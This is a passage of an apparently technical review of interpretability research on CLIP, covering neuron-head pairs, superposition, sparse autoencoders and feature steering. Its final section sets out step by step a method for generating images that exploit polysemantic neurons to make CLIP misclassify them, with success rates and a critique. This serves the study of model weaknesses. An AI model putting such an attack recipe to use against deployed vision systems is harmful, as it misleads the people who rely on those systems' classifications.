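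The researchers also looked for broader patterns in the neuron weights of all the emotion words. When they summarised the weights with two factors, these roughly matched two scales that psychologists use, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense. With seven factors, they nearly recovered a standard list of basic emotions, with affection in place of disgust. Each list of weights is the text embedding multiplied by a fixed matrix, so words with similar text embeddings get similar weights whatever the neurons respond to. The patterns are therefore limited evidence about the image encoder, and could come mostly from the text encoder.

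### ImageNet with three neurons per class

Goh and colleagues also trained a sparse linear probe on the neurons with ImageNet's labels, without the text encoder. The probe used only about three neurons per class. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of images. Random guessing would achieve 0.5%, and Radford and colleagues report 95% for their best CLIP model without any training on the labels.

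The probe's weights are easy to interpret because there are so few. A bird neuron counts as evidence for the bald eagle, the magpie and the albatross, and a string instrument neuron for the violin, the banjo and the cello. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and the neurons follow that hierarchy very roughly. Some groupings are not in WordNet. For example, several water-related classes share an underwater neuron.

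The result shows that a few neurons carry a surprising amount of information about each class. But the probe learned its weights from the labels, so CLIP's own embedding may not use these neurons in the same way.

### The exact sum

Bu and Gandelsman replaced the bilinear approximation with an exact sum. Each token that enters the attention pooling layer has C entries, one per neuron. Multiplying a token by a head's matrix gives the same result as multiplying each entry by the matching row and adding up the rows:

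$$z_i\,W_{VO}^{h} = \sum_{n=1}^{C} z_{i,n}\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is neuron n's entry in token i, including the learned position vector, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is row n of head h's matrix. (The published formula has the whole token $z_i$ on the right, where it should have only the nth entry.) The head multiplies each token by its attention weight $a_i^h(I)$, and the embedding is the total over all heads and tokens:

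$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h} s^{n,h}(I)\;W_{VO}^{n,h}, \qquad s^{n,h}(I) = \sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}$$

Each term is the contribution of one neuron-head pair. It consists of a number that depends on the image, $s^{n,h}(I)$, and a row of weights that doesn't.

The 2021 formula is the special case in which a neuron has the same activation $x_n$ at every location and the position vectors are left out. The attention weights then don't matter, because they sum to one, so $s^{n,h}$ equals $x_n$ for every head and the neuron contributes $x_n$ times the sum of its rows. The matrix W in the approximation is therefore the sum of all the heads' matrices, and each neuron has a single direction by assumption.

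This assumption ignores differences in how the heads weight the tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the first of two tokens and 0 on the second, and its row is (1, 0) for head A and (0, 1) for head B. If head A gives the first token a weight of 0.75 and head B gives it 0.25, the neuron contributes (3, 1). If the weights are swapped, it contributes (1, 3). The approximation uses the neuron's average activation of 2, so it gives (2, 2) in both cases.

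This qualifies the explanation of typographic attacks. A neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" uses the same rows for each. But if some heads attend more to writing and others more to objects, the neuron's total contribution will point in somewhat different directions for the word and the animal. Bu and Gandelsman did not compare words with objects, so the size of this difference is unknown.

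Bu and Gandelsman found that the class token in these ResNets always attends very strongly to the last token, which represents the bottom right corner of the image. A neuron's activation there can therefore contribute much more to the embedding than its activation elsewhere. They also found fewer than 18 neurons that affect the strength of this attention. Like the second-order effect, the sum holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out those neurons' influence on them.

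### One direction per pair, several per neuron

Bu and Gandelsman ran their main experiments on RN50x16, which uses about 16 times the computation of a ResNet-50. Its 3,072 neurons and 48 heads form 147,456 neuron-head pairs. For each pair, they used the first principal component of its 50 largest contributions over 1,000 ImageNet images as the direction. They did the same for whole neurons. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when approximations along these directions replace the original contributions. It also includes results for several directions per neuron and for the larger RN50x64.

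| Contributions replaced with | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |

The result for pairs follows from the formula, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. A pair's direction can also be read from the model's weights, so finding it doesn't require 1,000 images.

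Using the row itself would also remove the sign ambiguity of a principal component. ResNet activations come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so whenever the neuron fires, it adds a positive multiple of the row. The sign of the row's dot product with a text's embedding shows whether the neuron's firing raises or lowers that text's score.

Directions can also be read from the weights of transformers. *From Weights to Concepts* splits each head's matrix in ViT-L/14 into 64 output directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions that a matrix amplifies most. It describes each direction with a few texts, without using images. The strongest direction for one head in layer 22 gets "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", while the strongest for a head in layer 23 gets several shades of red. A single head can write in many such directions,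 so one label for the whole head would leave out most of what it can do. However, the weights show only what a head can write, and how much it writes depends on the tokens and the attention weights.

A whole neuron's contributions do not lie along a single direction, and the loss of 2.9 points in RN50x64 confirms this in a second model. The contributions could spread over 48 dimensions, one for each head, but four directions recover all but 0.7 points in RN50x16. Most of what matters for classification therefore lies in a few directions per neuron.

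The comparison between pairs and neurons is uneven, though. Using one direction per pair keeps 48 numbers per neuron for each image, while using one direction per neuron keeps only one, so the description using pairs should be more accurate. The advantage of pairs is that each has an exact direction that can be labelled, but there are 147,456 of them to label.

### Why transformer neurons looked one-dimensional

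In ViT-B/32, by contrast, Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron was enough to preserve accuracy, even though it explained only about half the variance in layer 9.

Part of the contrast comes from how the two models were tested. In the transformer, the researchers replaced the second-order effects of one layer at a time with an approximation and left the rest of the embedding intact. Other layers may carry the same information, which would hide errors in the approximation. In the ResNet, the neurons' contributions make up the whole embedding, so no other part of it can hide such errors.

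The two tests also have different baseline accuracies. Replacing every neuron's contribution in layer 9 with its average still leaves the transformer with 29.6% accuracy. In the ResNet, the same replacement would give every image the same embedding and reduce accuracy to 0.1%. One direction per neuron therefore recovers about 95% of the accuracy that this replacement would remove in RN50x16. In layer 9, where the replacement removes about 34 points, an equally good approximation would lose about 1.8 points. Gandelsman and colleagues call the actual loss negligible, so the transformer neurons probably did somewhat better, but the gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

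The fitting may also have made the ResNet neurons' directions less accurate. If a neuron responds strongly to only 2% of images, then 20 of the 1,000 images show its main effect, and the other 30 of the top 50 show a weaker effect. The principal component would mix the two. Fitting the directions on more images would show how much of the loss this explains.

There could also be a real difference between the architectures. Comparing the explained variance of individual neurons in both kinds of model would test this better than comparing accuracy. There is strong evidence that ResNet neurons need more than one direction, but weaker evidence that transformer neurons differ much from them.

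### A fifth of the pairs carries most of the accuracy

Bu and Gandelsman also tested how many pairs the model needs. They ranked the pairs by the length of their largest contributions, kept the top 20% and replaced the rest with their averages. Accuracy fell by only about 5 points. They kept the same pairs for every image, so this result differs from the transformer finding that each neuron matters on few images. A pair that matters for only one class can still be in the top 20%.

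Keeping whole neurons worked much worse than keeping neuron-head pairs. Keeping only the top 20% of neurons lowered accuracy by about 25 points. When only the top 10% were kept, accuracy was nearly 38 points lower with neurons than with pairs. Both methods keep the same number of paths at a given percentage, since 20% of the neurons with all their heads makes about 29,500 pairs. But keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs, including the weak ones, while ranking the pairs separately keeps the strongest ones from any neuron.

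CLIP may still need most of its neurons. The top 20% of pairs amounts to almost ten per neuron on average, so they may involve nearly all of the 3,072 neurons. The ranking comes from ImageNet photographs, and a task such as reading text might depend on other pairs. RN50x64 showed the same pattern on ImageNet.

### The butterfly neuron

To describe the pairs in words, Bu and Gandelsman used matching pursuit with the 30,000 most common English words. With 64 words per pair, the reconstructed embeddings gave better accuracy than the neuron baseline. The table shows the three words with the largest weights for three neurons and one pair from each:

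| Neuron and head | Top images | Words for the neuron | Words for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 624, head 21 | Butterflies; for the pair, clothing with butterflies | + wings; + butterfly; + kite | + butterfly; − roses; + grizzlies |
| 2384, head 35 | Routers | + kobe; − alfa; + redmond | + routers; − tutorials; − spur |
| 1300, head 46 | People | + smileys; + masterpieces; + affiliated | + cnn; − cto; − varsity |

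Splitting the neuron helps most in the second row, where "routers" appears only in the pair's list. In the first row, the pair's list has a word for the butterfly but none for the clothing. "Butterfly" was bound to rank high in that list, because the researchers chose the pair with the highest cosine similarity to that word. In the third row, neither list describes the pictures well.

Bu and Gandelsman found that the pair's direction is much less similar to the phrase "butterfly clothing" than to "butterfly" alone, so the missing "clothing" isn't just a gap in the list of words. The formula suggests that the difference comes from attention. All 48 pairs of neuron 624 share the same activations, so their top images can differ only because the heads attend to different places. Head 21 evidently gives more weight to the neuron's activations when the butterfly is on clothing. That preference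 affects the number $s^{n,h}(I)$ and not the row, so no list of words for the row would reveal it. A pair can therefore respond to butterfly clothing and still push the embedding towards "butterfly".

Bu and Gandelsman therefore looked for other sub-concepts in the images. They picked six neurons at random from thirty whose directions were close to some English word. ChatGPT compared each pair's top images with those of its neuron and proposed sub-concepts, and the researchers then inspected about five pairs per neuron. They found several sub-concepts for all six neurons. This shows that pairs with sub-concepts exist, but not how common they are, because the thirty neurons were chosen for having a clear meaning. The researchers also had no control to show how often ChatGPT would find a theme in a random selection of a neuron's images.

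Many pairs still respond to unrelated things. As a rough measure of this, Bu and Gandelsman took the top ten images for each neuron and each pair and calculated how widely the images' embeddings were scattered. Far more pairs than neurons had tightly grouped images. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so this would be true even if the same proportion of each had tightly grouped images. The images also came from a set of only 1,000, about one per ImageNet class if the classes were evenly represented. In that case, even a neuron with one clear meaning would have top images from several classes.

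### Tracking changes in a dataset

Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to segment images and to follow how a collection of images changes over time. The second idea comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who studied Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs labelled with model years from 1991 to 2012. They described each photograph with a sparse, weighted list of words, then averaged the weights of "yellow" and "convertible" for each year. The averages roughly tracked the actual shares of yellow cars and convertibles, including a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. However, the weights have no meaningful unit, so they can show that yellow cars became more common but not what percentage of cars were yellow.

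To do the same with pairs, Bu and Gandelsman chose, for each word, the five pairs whose directions were most similar to it. They divided the length of these pairs' contribution by the length of the whole embedding and compared the result with the actual share of cars matching the word in each year. The average correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

Bu and Gandelsman used a point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no label to a number. The figures therefore probably measure how well the pairs pick out yellow cars among each year's photographs, which differs slightly from tracking a change between years. The figures are still good evidence that pairs chosen only by their directions respond to the right property. Bu and Gandelsman did not report how well a simpler method would do, such as comparing each image embedding with the text "a yellow car".

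Both experiments tracked concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, but someone who monitors a dataset often doesn't know what will change. Bhalla and colleagues' test on the Waterbirds pictures was closer to this situation. In the training set, landbirds mostly appear on land, while the validation and test sets are balanced. The word with the largest average weight for landbirds in the training set was "bamboo", at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the validation and test sets, the weights were 0.010 and 0.008. The word lists thus revealed the imbalance in backgrounds without anyone having to choose "bamboo" as a concept to track.

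Neuron-head pairs could be used in the same way. A single run of the model gives the contributions of all 147,456 pairs for an image, so a program could find the pairs whose average contribution differs most between two datasets and look up their labels. The results would be only as accurate as the labels. For a pair like 624-21, the program would report more butterflies when the difference was actually in the clothes.

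## Neurons that carry several concepts, and attempts to separate them

Goh and colleagues judged 18% of the neurons they sampled to be polysemantic. Splitting a ResNet neuron into neuron-head pairs separates only some of its concepts. A network might use one neuron for unrelated concepts for several reasons, which have different consequences for separating those concepts.

### Three colours in two dimensions

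The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a layer of two neurons that must store the amounts of red, green and blue in a picture. If each neuron stored one colour, there would be no room for the third. The layer can instead store red along (1, 0), green along (−0.5, 0.87) and blue along (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart.

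The two activations are then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. We recover the amount of a colour by taking the dot product of the activations with that colour's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Colours present | Activations | Red recovered | Green recovered | Blue recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
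| All three equally | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single primary colour is recovered exactly. A mix of two is recovered at half strength, and white, which mixes all three, can't be told apart from black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that two activations are enough to identify any colour that mixes at most two of the three primaries. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

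Each neuron here responds to more than one colour. The first rises for red and falls for green and blue, and the second rises for green and falls for blue, so identifying the colour requires both neurons. A neuron measured after a ReLU can't fall below zero, but it can still rise for two concepts.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements. The networks were trained to compress five features into two dimensions, then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

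Superposition seems likely in CLIP. OpenAI gathered its training images with 500,000 search queries, but the last block of RN50x4 has only 2,560 neurons, and most images show only a few of the things those queries name.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has room to give each concept its own neuron, so finding one is not enough to show superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two concepts stored along two neurons, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both concepts then activate the second neuron equally, but their directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers both concepts fully.

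How likely such a rotation is depends on the part of the network. Elhage and colleagues explain that a non-linearity such as a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to line up concepts with neurons. The residual stream has no such non-linearity, so its coordinates are no more special than any other directions, and Elhage and colleagues generally don't call them neurons.

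A neuron may also come to carry several concepts by chance. Weights start out random, so it may respond slightly to two unrelated concepts at first, and training may then strengthen both responses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites recent work in which polysemanticity arose even though the network had enough capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats superposition as one of several causes.

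### A test with coloured shapes

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for superposition in CLIP ViT-L/14. They drew 500 pictures, each with one to five simple objects that varied in shape (five options), colour (six) and position (five). For each of 24,576 units in the MLP layers, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 properties occurred. They then looked for units whose counts were concentrated on a few properties.

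Unit 563 in layer 16 responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink. Its activation maps were high for pictures containing these and low for a picture with only a triangle. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues conclude that CLIP stores the properties in superposition.

The mixed responses are real, but the study concludes too much from them. Its units are the 1,024 outputs of each MLP layer, which are coordinates of what the layer adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used here. We would expect mixed responses from coordinates with no special status. The study also didn't test whether the directions for circles, squares and pink overlap, as they must in superposition.

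The researchers also tried to link superposition to CLIP's tendency to attach a colour to the wrong object. For each pair of properties, they added up the two properties' shares of the counts over the 1,000 most selective units. Pairs with high totals tended to have image embeddings that were closer together and easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak. But this total doesn't measure whether the two properties share units. It is 2 when one unit responds only to circles and another only to pink, and also when both units respond half to circles and half to pink.

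### Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip

Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to concepts that are unrelated in meaning but similar in spelling. Goh and colleagues found one neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. They called these neurons "conjoined" because the concepts seem to overlap superficially in one respect and then generalize in different directions.

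This differs from an ordinary mixed neuron, such as one in Inception v1 that responds to both cars and cat heads. The researchers concluded that the Inception neuron responds to two separate things, rather than to a shared feature such as the slight resemblance between headlights and a cat's eyes. They based this on feature visualisation, which produced both a complete cat's head with whiskers and the chrome and corners of a car.

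They offered several explanations for conjoined neurons:

- The resemblance may be a coincidence. Each concept has so many associated words and images that some overlap is likely.
- The neuron may be left over from early in training, when CLIP couldn't yet tell the words apart.
- CLIP may still confuse the words in some cases, such as very large lettering.
- Sharing a neuron may make it easier to pack in many concepts, as in superposition.

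Superposition alone doesn't explain why concepts that share a neuron have similarly spelled names. Sharing causes errors when the concepts appear together, so superposition favours combining concepts that rarely appear together, whether or not their names look alike. The explanation based on early training does predict similar spelling, and researchers could test it with copies of the model saved during training. If it is right, the Philadelphia neuron in an early copy should respond to almost any word that begins with "Phil".

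*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes a related problem in language models, where a neuron can look polysemantic because its inputs contain the same word with different meanings. A neuron that fires for a river bank and a savings bank may only detect the word "bank". Researchers could use pictures without writing to distinguish this case from a conjoined neuron in CLIP. A neuron that only detects the letters "Phil" shouldn't respond to a photograph of Philadelphia with no text in it.

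### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers have used three signs that a CLIP neuron is polysemantic. They look for unrelated subjects among its top images or for unrelated texts in its sparse description. Bu and Gandelsman use a third, the scatter of the top images' embeddings, which they measure with a quantity called inertia:

$$\text{inertia} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert^2$$

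Here $u_i$ is the embedding of the i-th top image, scaled to length one, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the ten. The inertia is 0 if all ten embeddings are identical, and 5 if five point one way and five point in a perpendicular direction.

A neuron's top images can fail to match its text list because what activates the neuron may differ from what it adds to the image embedding. Inertia compares whole pictures, including backgrounds and styles that may have nothing to do with the neuron. Goh and colleagues found that the vectors for pictures of two different words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both pictures showed black text on white.

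The table shows how the measures could disagree. Only the images and texts for the router neuron are published results. The other entries are the results each measure would probably give.

| What the neuron responds to | Top images | Text list | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and words | One concept | One concept | High, so several concepts |
| Unrelated words in black on white | Several concepts | Several concepts | Low, so one concept |
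| Routers (ResNet neuron 2384) | One concept | Several: "kobe", "alfa", "redmond" | Low, so one concept |

The router neuron's list could be misleading for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity. The list describes a single direction, although ResNet neurons usually need several, and matching pursuit can give a large weight to an irrelevant word. It is therefore unclear whether a neuron that looks mixed on only one of these measures carries several concepts.

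### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers can try to find those directions instead of interpreting the neurons one by one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of candidate directions, called features, from a layer's activations. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained one on each of three CLIP transformers. For a token v, it works as follows:

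1. **Encode.** Subtract a learned offset b from the token and multiply by a matrix, which gives a score for every feature. The model ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers per token, and its autoencoder has 24,576 features.
2. **Keep a few.** Set all but the highest scores to zero. Ro and colleagues kept an average of 30 per token.
3. **Reconstruct.** Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, add up the results and add b back.

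$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}^{T}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}\,f + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error $\lVert v-\hat{v}\rVert^2$ small. It uses no concept labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

In the colour example, suppose the autoencoder has found the three directions, uses them for both encoding and reconstruction, and keeps only the highest-scoring feature. A red picture has activations (1, 0) and scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the autoencoder keeps red and reconstructs (1, 0) exactly. A picture with both red and green has activations (0.5, 0.87), and the two colours tie for the highest score at 0.5. If the autoencoder keeps red, it reconstructs (0.5, 0) and loses the second activation.

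### Steering CLIP with features

Joseph and colleagues tested whether features in ViT-B/32 can control CLIP's output. They set one feature at a time to a high value in the residual stream and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of 5,000 words. They gave each feature a score, which is about 1/n if the feature moves all the probability to n words in equal shares. Of the 12,000 features they tested in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. One of the strongest was a feature for dragons.

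A high steerability score doesn't guarantee that a feature carries only one concept. Joseph and colleagues note that a feature could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still count as steerable.

They also compared features with "neurons", their term for residual-stream coordinates. In a sample of 25% of each, the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the coordinates about 50. But the sample contained about 12,000 features and only 192 coordinates, so the features reached about one word for every 22 sampled and the coordinates one for every four. The autoencoder offers many more ways to steer the model, but this result doesn't show that a typical feature works better than a typical coordinate. A comparison with 12,000 random directions would be fairer, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will favour some word.

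Better evidence comes from a task where CLIP had to classify celebrities as male or female without being misled by blond hair. When Joseph and colleagues switched off features related to blondness, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. The published percentages fit a group of 180 people, so about six more were classified correctly. When accuracy in the other groups was allowed to fall by up to 4 points, the best result for the worst-performing group was 86.7% with features, 80.6% with coordinates and 78.9% with random features. The features evidently isolate blond hair better than the coordinates do, just as the features in the same study's typographic defence partly isolated written words.

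### Tracing features from layer to layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes how features in one layer affect those in the next. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP and two other transformers, and labelled 6,600 features by hand. To explain a classification, they chose the last-layer features that mattered most for the class, then worked backwards through the layers, choosing the features in each that most affected the ones already chosen. These features form a circuit, a small network that should account for the classification.

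In a transformer trained only to classify images, the circuit for a Granny Smith apple began with features for green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6, for round fruit by layer 8, and for Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

To test the circuits, the researchers set everything outside them to its median value and measured how much of the class score survived. The table gives the results for CLIP on 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

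| How the circuit was chosen | Raw neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Basic method | 29.2% | 50.7% |
| Full method | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Features clearly give a more compact explanation. Part of this advantage is expected, because most features are inactive on any one image, so a small circuit can include nearly all the active ones. The raw neurons here also appear to be residual-stream coordinates, most of which are active on every image.

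A separate test supports the links between features. Removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activation of its later features by an average of 53.8%, compared with 31.1% for random circuits. But the method skips the attention and MLP steps, so it can't identify which neurons produced a feature.

### Features that depend on the rest of the image

Ro and colleagues tested how much of an image a feature depends on. They took two crops of the same image, offset by one patch, so most patches appeared in both with identical pixels. They then measured how far the feature's activation moved within the shared area. A feature that detects fur should activate on the same patches of fur in both crops, while one that depends on the whole scene may activate in different places.

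Most features stayed in place, but 15% to 32%, depending on the model, formed a separate group that moved a lot. These context-dependent features were most active on the patch tokens with unusually large norms that Jiang and colleagues traced to register neurons. The images that activated these features most also tended to have less in common. A feature can therefore look polysemantic because it carries information about the whole scene.

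The researchers removed each group from the patch tokens and trained simple classifiers on what remained. The segmentation score, out of 100, measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Model and task | Nothing removed | Context-dependent features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
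| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ImageNet accuracy | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| ViT-B/16, segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14, segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Local features are clearly important for segmentation, but their group is two to six times larger than the other, and the researchers didn't remove random groups of the same size for comparison. The classification results are less consistent, since removing either group helped the third model. The patch tokens come from the last layer, where no attention step remains to carry their information to the class token. The results therefore describe what the patch tokens contain, not what reaches CLIP's image embedding.

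### Choosing between neurons and features

Analyzing neurons requires no extra training, and everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons to work with. Their output weights are part of CLIP, so the second-order calculation can use them directly. The drawback is that many neurons have no single meaning.

Learned features are usually easier to interpret than raw neurons. In the residual replacement study, people rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features clearer.

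The features learned by an autoencoder depend on training choices, especially how many features can be active at once. Joseph and colleagues trained one set of autoencoders on an MLP layer's output. One with about 417 active features per token explained 77.7% of the variance. Another explained 98.2%, but used about 1,978 active features to represent a token of only 768 numbers. Ro and colleagues' autoencoders, with about 30 active features, left 10% to 18% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder may matter to CLIP.

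A feature can also mix concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this happens when concepts often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. Suppose sky and grass each appear independently in 90% of pictures. They appear together in 81%, so an autoencoder with a tight limit on active features can use one feature for the pair instead of two.

Good test scores don't prove that an autoencoder's features are real parts of the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Their survey also lists cases where an autoencoder splits one concept across several features, or learns different features from a different random start.

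Neurons are the better starting point for studying how CLIP builds its image embedding, because they do the computing. Features seem more useful for finding a concept and switching it off. The studies of CLIP described here don't directly compare features with MLP neurons measured after the non-linearity, so it is unknown how much clearer the features are than those neurons.

The two approaches can be combined, because the second-order calculation works for any vector that forms part of a token. Researchers could pass each feature's direction through the later heads and describe the result with text. Passing the reconstruction error through the same heads separately would show how much of the effect on the image embedding the features miss.

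## Making misleading images from concepts that share a neuron

If one neuron pushes the image embedding towards two concepts, CLIP may classify a picture of one as the other. For example, if a neuron pushes towards both "elephant" and "dog", a picture of an elephant next to a cat may activate it, and CLIP may then score "dog" above "cat" although the picture contains no dog. Gandelsman and colleagues used the sparse text descriptions of neurons to find such combinations automatically, then generated pictures of them.

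Suppose the cat alone scores 2.2 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", and adding the elephant makes the shared neuron add 0.6 to "dog". "Dog" then scores higher than "cat", 2.4 to 2.2. "Elephant" may score higher still, but a program that chooses only between "cat" and "dog" will report a dog.

### From two class names to a picture

The method needs a true class, which the picture will show, and a wrong class, which CLIP should choose instead.

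1. Subtract the text embedding of the true class from that of the wrong class. The difference, v, points from the true class towards the wrong one.
2. Take the dot product of v with the direction of every neuron in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32. Keep the 100 neurons with the largest values, ignoring the sign. This is about 1% of the neurons in those layers.
3. Score each of the 30,000 most common English words by its weight in those neurons' descriptions.
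4. Remove synonyms of the wrong class and give the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, Llama 3. It writes 50 short scene descriptions that combine the true class with things from the list and avoid the wrong class.
5. Discard any description that names the wrong class, and pick ten of the rest at random.
6. Have an image generator, DeepFloyd IF, draw ten pictures of each, which makes 100.

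The vector v is useful because its dot product with an image embedding is the wrong class's lead over the true class, once the text embeddings are scaled to length one. CLIP gives the wrong answer when this lead is positive. The score of word j is

$$w_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_j^{n}\,\langle v, r_n\rangle$$

Here $r_n$ is the direction of neuron n, $\langle v, r_n\rangle$ is its alignment with v, and $\gamma_j^n$ is the word's weight in the neuron's description. Suppose two neurons have alignments of 0.3 and −0.2, and "elephant" has weights of 0.5 and −0.4 in their descriptions. The word's score is 0.3 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

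The second neuron counts in the word's favour because its alignment and the word's weight are both negative, so their product is positive. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect this product. If we reversed the neuron's direction, its alignment would be 0.2, the word's weight would be 0.4, and the product would still be 0.08.

The score therefore can't distinguish a neuron that pushes towards both "elephant" and "dog" from one that pushes away from both. A neuron's activation can barely fall below zero, so adding an elephant won't make a neuron that pushes away from "dog" start pushing towards it. The elephant would help the attack only by making the neuron fire less.

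The attack also depends on what activates a neuron, which the descriptions don't cover. A neuron could push the embedding towards "elephant" without responding to elephants, in which case an elephant in the picture would have no effect through that neuron.

### Results on five pairs of classes

Gandelsman and colleagues took their class names from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the method with three other ways of choosing the words. The first used 100 random neurons. The second used descriptions of the neurons' indirect effects, and the third used no neurons at all, only the words whose text embeddings were most similar to v. The table gives the average number of successes per 100 pictures over three repeats, with the standard deviation:

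| True class → CLIP's answer | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 3.7 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |

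The second-order method came first in all five tests. If the four methods were equally good and the tests independent, a given method would do that about one time in 1,000. This consistency is better evidence than most individual rows. The advantage is clear for dogs as deer and for ships as trucks, but for birds as frogs, the spreads are too large to distinguish 8.0 from 5.0 with only three repeats.

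The 100 pictures in each repeat are also less informative than 100 independent ones, because they come from only ten descriptions. If five or six pictures fooled CLIP in a repeat, they could all have come from one especially misleading description.

The success rates are low. Apart from the pictures of dogs, CLIP classified more than nine in ten correctly. Producing 1,000 pictures of horses that CLIP misclassifies as automobiles would require generating about 19,000 pictures. That may not deter an attacker who can run CLIP on each picture and keep the ones that work, since the method requires no optimisation and little computing power.

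After generating the pictures, the researchers removed by hand any that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one. This step is necessary because "deer" is a reasonable answer for a picture that contains a deer. But they don't report how many pictures they removed, or whether whoever removed them knew which method had produced each one. The whole effect is five or six pictures, so a few doubtful decisions could change it noticeably.

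The success rate also depends on limiting CLIP to two labels. In a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, "truck" would have to score higher than eight other classes as well as "ship", so this particular error would be rarer. If any wrong answer counted as a success, the rate could be higher. If the list included the added objects, CLIP might often choose one of those, which would correctly describe part of the picture.

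Gandelsman and colleagues also show pictures of traffic signs, including ones that make CLIP confuse a stop sign with a yield sign. They give no success rates for these, so the examples show that such errors are possible but not how easily the method produces them.

### Did the shared neurons cause the errors?

Strange scenes alone are not enough to fool CLIP, since the random-neuron pictures also contained odd combinations of objects and almost none of them fooled it. The similar-words baseline, which picks words close to the wrong class in the joint space, worked less well than choosing them through the neurons. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the words closest to v are probably often synonyms of the wrong class. The filter removes those synonyms, which may have left the baseline with weaker words.

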